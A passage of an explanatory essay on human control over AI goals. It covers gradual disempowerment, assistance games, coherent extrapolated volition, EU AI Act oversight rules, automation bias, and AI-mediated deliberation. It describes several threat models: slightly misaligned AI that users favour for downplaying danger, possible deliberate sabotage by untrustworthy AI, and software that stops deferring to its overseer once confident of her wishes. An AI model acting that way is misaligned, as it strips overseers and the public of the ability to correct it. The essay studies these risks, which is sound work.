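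They argue that these systems serve people because people vote, choose what to buy and do the work that institutions depend on. A government funded by workers' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, that reason becomes weaker, even if no minister wishes anyone harm.

In the economy, people would lose their wages and their part in business decisions. In culture, AI would produce more and more of what they read and watch. In government, officials would increasingly rely on AI to write and apply the law. Each change would make the others harder to resist. For example, people with less money have less influence over politics. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

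Competition keeps the process going. Defenders of the argument imagine two rival teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defenders expect it to be the one that didn't insist on human control.

How much this matters depends on whether human control shrinks a company once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two companies are the same size and both grow by 10% a year. If one gives up a fifth of its size, once, to set up reliable human control, it will always have 44% of their combined size. If human control instead slows its growth to 5% a year, its share falls to about 20% after 30 years and 6% after 60.

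Critics tend to expect a one-time disadvantage, because an AI system that reliably serves people could compete as hard as any rival and still let them decide how to use what it earns. Defenders expect the disadvantage to recur, because people would have to check every new system before trusting it, and less careful rivals would skip the checks. Nobody has the data yet to show which side is right.

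AI developers already describe a milder form of this pressure. Anthropic says it would probably be good to slow AI development to give society more time to prepare, and it expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. It argues that pausing alone would mainly change which company is ahead. Anthropic has commercial reasons to say this, but if the statement is sincere, competition is keeping it from a slowdown it thinks would probably be good.

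### Would a few people keep control?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough, accepts much of the argument but predicts a different result. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own shares, land and companies. If AI systems own nothing, all the income goes to these owners, and if AI systems earn money, governments can tax it.

The essay makes similar points about culture and the state. AI may produce most films and songs, but people with money will decide which to pay for. It is also hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would all lose power if truthful AI advisers were warning them, since there are few enough of these leaders to make a deal.

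The author therefore expects power to end up with a small number of people, unless AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its users do not share. The author guesses, without giving a calculation, that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Even if the essay is right, most people would lose much of their say over what society pursues. A bus driver who has lost her job and owns no shares may not care much whether a billionaire or a machine makes the decisions. The essay is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it makes it seem more likely that ordinary people would.

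Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument also question whether the owners would be in charge. Companies and governments build and use most AI, and they may serve people less faithfully than they appear to. An AI system perfectly loyal to a company could help it grow in ways that neither its customers nor its shareholders would have chosen. Shareholders already struggle to control their boards, as Aghion and Tirole noted, and would struggle more if they could not follow what the company's AI was doing.

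*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how everyone might lose power after all. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries are competing, and slightly misaligned AI gives its users an advantage. These users adopt beliefs that justify using it and prefer AI systems that play down the danger. People who object use less AI, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks.

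People could lose the choice of goals this way only if AI stayed slightly misaligned for years. The essay doubts that it would, because millions of AI systems would be working on the misalignment in the meantime. Those systems would either be trustworthy enough to help fix it or so untrustworthy that the main danger would be deliberate sabotage.

### Would people push back?

A slow loss of control gives people time to notice it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could respond as problems appear, when they will understand the problems better and have more capable AI to help.

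*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the gradual scenarios more broadly, for leaving out much of what sociologists know about conflict. Jedlička, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes each loss lead to further losses. In his view, they leave out feedback that slows the process, such as people organising against it, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

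He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. People might likewise act on their fear of losing control to AI long before they lose it. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity", and he thinks it could be among the most serious disruptions AI brings.

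He is right that a forecast of steady decline has to explain why nobody stops it. But he claims only that resistance would make the future less predictable, not that it would succeed. Resistance also needs leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and gradual disempowerment is a theory about how that need disappears. A slow process may therefore give people more time to respond but weaken their means of doing so.

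The passengers who lost their evening bus, for example, can still complain to the council, and the council can still order the director to bring it back. But if she has to ask the software how that would affect the service, it will base its answer on the same score that led to the cut.

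## Should people keep the final say over goals, and what would make it real?

Having the final say over goals means being able to set, change or reject them, even if AI does all the other work. Whether the bus director should have this power is a question about values. She has it on paper, but her ability to use it depends on how the city organises her work.

### Reasons to keep it

Some choices lose part of their value when somebody else makes them. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Suppose a matchmaking system could predict perfectly whom a woman would be happiest with. Most people would still object if the system arranged the wedding without asking her, even if she would have picked the same man. This reason for keeping the final say is strongest for decisions about a person's own life and weaker for a city budget,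 where each resident has a tiny share of the choice and every decision binds people who voted against it.

People who bear the results of a decision also need someone to hold accountable. The passenger who lost her evening bus can vote against the councillors responsible, but she can't vote out the software. Having a person sign off on the decision is not enough to make that person accountable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to people's reasons, and tracing requires that somebody understood the system and was able to influence it. A director who signs timetables she doesn't understand fails the tracing condition, so she would take the blame for decisions she did not really make. Accountability is therefore a reason to give her real authority as well as the title.

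Public goals need legitimacy too, meaning that people who lose out have reason to accept the decision. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of donated kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, the rules were based on how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. A computer can rank patients by any formula in seconds, but agreeing on a new one took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. The resulting algorithm weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it.

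Uncertainty about values is a further reason to be cautious and prefer choices that people can reverse. Suppose the council sees a 70% chance that demolishing the market hall would gain the city 10 points, and a 30% chance that residents would regret it and the city would lose 15. Demolishing it now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points on average. If the council waits a year, losing 1 point, and learns how residents feel, it will demolish the hall only if they wouldn't regret it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 points on average.

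This calculation favours waiting whether people or AI decide, since a council can demolish a hall just as irreversibly as software can. The calculation supports human control over goals only if that control is hard to regain, as it would be if the gradual disempowerment argument is right. People who are unsure whether AI should choose goals would then have a reason to keep control for now. But waiting has drawbacks too. While Americans debated the kidney formula, transplants were still allocated under the old rules.

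### Reasons to give some of it up

People often choose goals badly. They put off saving for old age, and governments favour projects that will pay off before the next election. People know this and sometimes limit their own choices. Since 1997, for example, the British government has set the goal, a target for inflation, but left interest rates to the Bank of England, partly because ministers are tempted to cut rates before an election. Constitutions go further by making some goals hard for a majority to pursue, but people wrote them and can amend them. These precedents support limiting how people choose goals more than they support letting something else choose.

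A second complaint is that councils answer to voters, which leaves out children, people not yet born, animals and foreigners who live downstream. An AI system could work out what a flood barrier would mean for somebody living in 2100 and argue on that person's behalf. Somebody would still have to decide how much that person's interests count against those of today's taxpayers, so this is a reason to give the system a voice, or perhaps the power to delay a decision, but not the final say. The complaint also shows that "people should decide" is incomplete, because a child has little reason to care that humans kept control if those humans ignored her.

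People may also add error to a machine's judgement. The best evidence is the "augmentation trap" in the venture tournament, where Gemini's ranking became less accurate when it was combined with an investor's. But the researchers could tell this only because they had already decided what counted as success and could look up the result.

The kidney rules show that this argument applies to forecasts but not to goals. If a doctor rejects a forecast that a kidney will last 12 years, later records will show who was right. If she is usually wrong, the hospital should stop letting her adjust the forecasts. But if she says that years spent waiting should count for more and expected years of life for less, no later record will show that she was wrong, because she has changed what counts as success.

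In practice, people mix forecasts with value judgements. A doctor who says that a patient "deserves" a kidney may believe she is making a moral judgement when she is overestimating his chance of recovery. People can also be mistaken about their goals, as Lonnie was about milk. But nobody has a score showing that an AI system chooses goals more accurately than people do. The evidence therefore supports leaving more of the forecasting to machines, but it has almost no bearing on who should set the weights.

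### A machine that is unsure what people want

Two well-known proposals fall between giving AI a fixed goal and making people approve everything it does. In one of them, *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that developers should not give a powerful machine a fixed goal, because they will leave something out. He proposes that the machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and treat people's behaviour as its main evidence.

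Russell and his colleagues call the formal version an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person starts out knowing what determines it. The machine therefore gains by watching, asking, and letting the person switch it off.

A small example shows why. Suppose planning software is considering a new timetable. With probability *p* the director would want it, which is worth 1. Otherwise it does harm worth −1. Keeping the old timetable is worth 0. If the software goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

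*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If it asks a director who is never wrong, it goes ahead only when the timetable is good, so the expected value is *p*, which is never lower. Now suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Asking is then worth *p* − ε, and it beats acting alone only if

ε < 1 − *p*

The software should ask as long as she makes fewer mistakes than it would by acting without asking. Say she is wrong 10% of the time. When the software is 70% sure, asking is worth 0.60 and acting 0.40. After years of watching her, it is 95% sure. Asking is now worth 0.85 and acting 0.90, so it stops asking.

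If the software has learned what she wants, she gets better timetables. But she has the final say only while it is uncertain about her preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It becomes dangerous if the software is wrong about what she wants, which can happen even when it is 95% sure.

Behaviour also fits more than one set of preferences. A man who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or he may want to stop and keep failing. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a machine cannot separate people's goals from their mistakes by observing behaviour alone, even if it favours the simplest explanation. Somebody has to supply assumptions about how people make mistakes, and those assumptions partly determine which goals the machine infers. Russell accepts that machines will need a model of how people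 go wrong. When people want different things, he leans towards giving everyone's preferences equal weight, which is itself a choice about values.

### What people would want if they were wiser

In 2004, Yudkowsky made his own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. He begins with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction but not his wish. Yudkowsky extends this to humanity, proposing that a very powerful AI work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI should then act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

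Aiming AI at what people would want on reflection, rather than at what they want now, is attractive because nobody has to fix today's values for ever. If Athenians of the fifth century BC had built an obedient superintelligence, it might still be enforcing slavery, whereas one aimed at what they would want with much more knowledge and reflection might not be.

The proposal resembles the full-information theories and shares their problems, including Connie Rosati's question of why a person should defer to a version of herself she would not recognise. Applying it to everyone creates more problems. Wiser people might still disagree about abortion or how to treat animals, and then the AI would hold back on many of the questions people most want answered. The AI's designers would also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and what counts as an improvement. Someone who thinks religious faith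 is a form of wisdom would extrapolate differently from someone who thinks it is an error.

Yudkowsky also considered a "last judge", a person who could review the result and veto it. But a judge with today's values might reject what a wiser humanity would want, and if she approves a result because she cannot follow the reasoning, her approval is a weak safeguard. So under this proposal, the goal is derived from people's wishes, but no living person chooses it.

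### What European law requires

Most legal protection for human control is about checking what a system produces. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

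- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities may be exempt. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Another article requires organisations that use a system to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority.

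These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates as December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and lending, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

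Article 14 aims to limit risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use a system for its "intended purpose" or misuse it in foreseeable ways. Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants by how long they are likely to stay. A recruiter who thinks this is a bad way to choose colleagues can override the ranking for one applicant or decline to use it in a particular case. But Article 14 gives her no say over the software's purpose. It protects people's ability to check outputs, and it covers goals only when they threaten health, safety or rights.

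### Do human overseers catch errors?

The experiments are discouraging. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, though this doesn't mean that they did worse with AI than without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions dermatologists who became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment in which an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities in them, because people anchored on the number.

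The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people alone had outperformed the AI.

An overseer can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. The overseer corrects 20 of these mistakes but overturns 30 correct decisions, which leaves 60 mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says good oversight also has to reduce the risks of human intervention. It says effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether her interventions work.

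But every departure from the right answer counts as a mistake in these experiments, even when the recruiter rejects a correct forecast because she disagrees with the purpose. So the experiments are good evidence against relying on people to catch a machine's mistakes, but weak evidence about whether people should choose its goals.

Telling people to beware of automation bias may not help much either. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A recruiter with two minutes per applicant will lean on the ranking even if she was trained not to. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares checklists with experiments as ways to test whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm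 that a stop button exists, but only an experiment can show whether people press it when they should, and experiments require much more expertise.

Weak human oversight can do harm by leading people to trust an AI system more than its safety warrants. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they are told that a human is involved, and that people often oversee such systems poorly.

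### Choosing the criteria before seeing the options

People who want to keep control over goals have to act before a system has produced anything to check. One way is to write down their criteria before seeing the options. Otherwise, a persuasive proposal can lead them to adopt whatever criteria make it look good.

The psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested something similar in 2005. They asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief, one with street experience and the other with formal education. People rated education as more important when the man had it than when the woman did. The bias disappeared when people committed to their criteria before learning who had which qualities.

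Medical trials give larger-scale but less clear evidence. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things about the trials changed too, but the drop fits the idea that researchers used to choose their measure of success after seeing the results.

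This arrangement protects the choice of goals because people set the criteria before they have a favourite option to defend. Its weakness is that people often discover what they care about by looking at the options, as the nurse did when she read the hospital's plan for shorter waits. A sensible version therefore lets people change the criteria, as long as they record the change and the reason, and then rescore every option.

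### Asking for rival framings

Criteria chosen early can still leave something out, like the low-rent homes in the city's table. People can guard against this by asking for several framings of the problem before they settle on one. A council might ask for one framing of its transport problem based on journeys, another on access to hospitals, and a third on where people can afford to live.

Research on a related habit is promising. In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Participants favoured studies that agreed with them even when told to be fair, but not when asked how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. The experiment only covered how people weigh evidence, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether rival framings from an AI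 system lead people to better goals.

The framings also need to come from different sources, because those from a single model may share its blind spots. In the debate that Csaszar and colleagues published, James Evans reports that scientists who use AI tools receive 160% more citations but ask a narrower range of questions, because they move towards established subjects with plenty of data. Ambitious scientists may have been keener to adopt the tools, which could explain some of the extra citations. The narrowing is still a reason to ask passengers and drivers to describe the problem before showing them the software's framings.

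Rival framings protect the choice of goals only if someone has time to compare them. A director who receives five framings and just picks the one marked "recommended" gains little from the other four.

### Letting people see the disagreement

Evans says commercial AI systems consider several points of view internally, select one answer, and present it as a polished recommendation. In doing so, he argues, "they effectively replace the user". He proposes that designers let people see the disagreement between these points of view and take part in it at several stages. His model is a good management team, whose members argue about substance without personal conflict.

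He bases this partly on his own group's experiments, in which people had to tell true information from false. As Evans describes them:

| What people received | How well they told true from false | How confident they felt |
|---|---|---|
| One credible recommendation | Poorly | Confident |
| An AI biased for or against their own view | Much better | Less confident |
| Two AIs arguing on either side of their view | Better | Confidence closer to their accuracy |

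If these results hold up, how a system presents its answer can matter as much as how capable it is. The results also suggest a commercial obstacle, since users may prefer the product that makes them feel sure of themselves, just as they prefer chatbots that flatter them.

The experiments tested whether people believed true statements, so they support the proposal as a way of checking outputs. The proposal would protect goals only if the systems disagreed about what matters. Suppose two AI advisers disagree about the market hall. A surveyor can settle whether repairs would cost 2 million euros, as one expects, or 5 million, as the other does. But if one gives the hall's history great weight and the other gives it none, the council has to decide. If a display mixed the two kinds of disagreement, councillors could think a better survey would resolve both. Designers would also have to avoid making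 settled facts look disputed just to create a disagreement.

### Approval when a goal changes

Many systems ask people to approve actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this being "in the loop". It distinguishes this from being "on the loop", where people watch and step in when something goes wrong, and "over the loop", where they set objectives and review overall performance. A city could strengthen the "over the loop" role by requiring people to approve any change to a goal or criterion.

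People would make better use of their time by reviewing only the decisions that change a criterion. Suppose the bus software makes 5,000 decisions a year and the director has 100 hours to review them. If she reviews them all, she can give each one 72 seconds. If only 20 change a criterion and she reviews just those, she can spend five hours on each. She would give up real authority over most routes but keep it over what the routes are for.

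It is hard to notice when a goal has changed. When the software moved the evening bus to the centre, the city stopped pursuing something it cared about, even though nobody had altered a criterion. The director would need a list of outcomes that may not get worse without her approval, such as access to the hospital from every estate after dark. Software could also monitor the trade-offs its proposals imply. If the council has approved a rate of about 60 homes per hectare, a plan that gives up 90 homes for one hectare should go back to the council. A new version of the software should also trigger a review, because it may weigh things differently under the same instructions. None of these triggers would have caught the omission of the market hall from the criteria, so the city would still need a way for residents to object.

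Institutions already use this principle. Shareholders vote on changes to a company's charter but not on its purchases, and most countries make a constitution harder to amend than a law. The AI Act similarly requires a new assessment of a high-risk system if its provider changes the intended purpose, although for many systems the provider carries out that assessment itself. Of the arrangements here, this one protects the choice of goals most directly, but it has the least evidence because nobody appears to have tested it with AI systems.

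### Can AI help groups decide what they want?

The director can approve a change of goal, but that does not make it the residents' goal. One way to involve residents is a citizens' assembly, in which a randomly selected group discusses a public question. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people can reach agreement when they reason together under the right conditions. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, which built the system, so the company was testing its own work, though the data are public.

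The participants, usually in groups of five, never spoke to each other. For each question:

1. Everyone privately wrote a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system ran a simulated election on those predictions.
4. People ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
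5. The system wrote revised statements, and people ranked those.

In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system with a human mediator, a participant they had trained and promised a bonus for winning statements. People preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. This comparison did not test professional mediators. In three other sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time, so their criticisms made a difference.

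The groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed with a position grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the proportion in complete agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read each other's opinions showed no such change. But opinions converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be private mediation itself rather than the machine.

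The system's statements also reflected minority opinions, not just the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers then held an online assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

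| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three is weaker, and views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the system's own slant had caused the shifts, although a test with 200 people could miss a small effect. Nobody checked facts or heard experts, so a group of misinformed people could have produced a well-written but inaccurate statement.

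The Habermas Machine comes closer to protecting the choice of goals than Article 14 does, because people discussed what their country should aim for and could criticise the result. But they did not choose the questions, which a language model drafted and the researchers vetted. A group asked only whether to lower the voting age will not reach a shared position on whether schools should teach politics. People would have more control if they could also propose and reject questions.

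### Larger groups, and the objections

Small groups cannot set a city's goals by themselves. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues warn that simply scaling up the original method might produce bland statements that offend nobody. They also warn that the model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting people see and correct its predictions.

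Grouping could let a minority view win. If every level decided by simple majority, a view held by six of the ten people at six of the ten tables in six of the ten clusters could win with the support of only 216 of the 1,000 residents (6 × 6 × 6). Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, and the Habermas Machine looks for broad agreement instead of a bare majority. But the people who decide the seating should still not have a stake in the result, because they could try to arrange it to favor one view.

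Other critics reject the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández's that the system's target, training data and voting method all contain a view of what discussion is for. The second point is hard to dispute, because DeepMind's researchers chose to maximise endorsement, whereas a union preparing for a strike might learn more from a clear statement of where its members disagree. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it because the process was fair. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion, which private mediation largely removes.

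Many people may not want to join discussions that AI helps to run. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in a discussion if AI was used this way, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The respondents had not tried such a system, so they might change their minds. Otherwise, an assembly run with AI would overrepresent people who trust AI, which would make its conclusions less legitimate.

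Even willing participants have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. This could include a night-shift nurse who has never been free for a council meeting, but the AI would be predicting what she would say about goals she may not have thought through. She could read what it said for her to check, but that would take the time it was meant to save.
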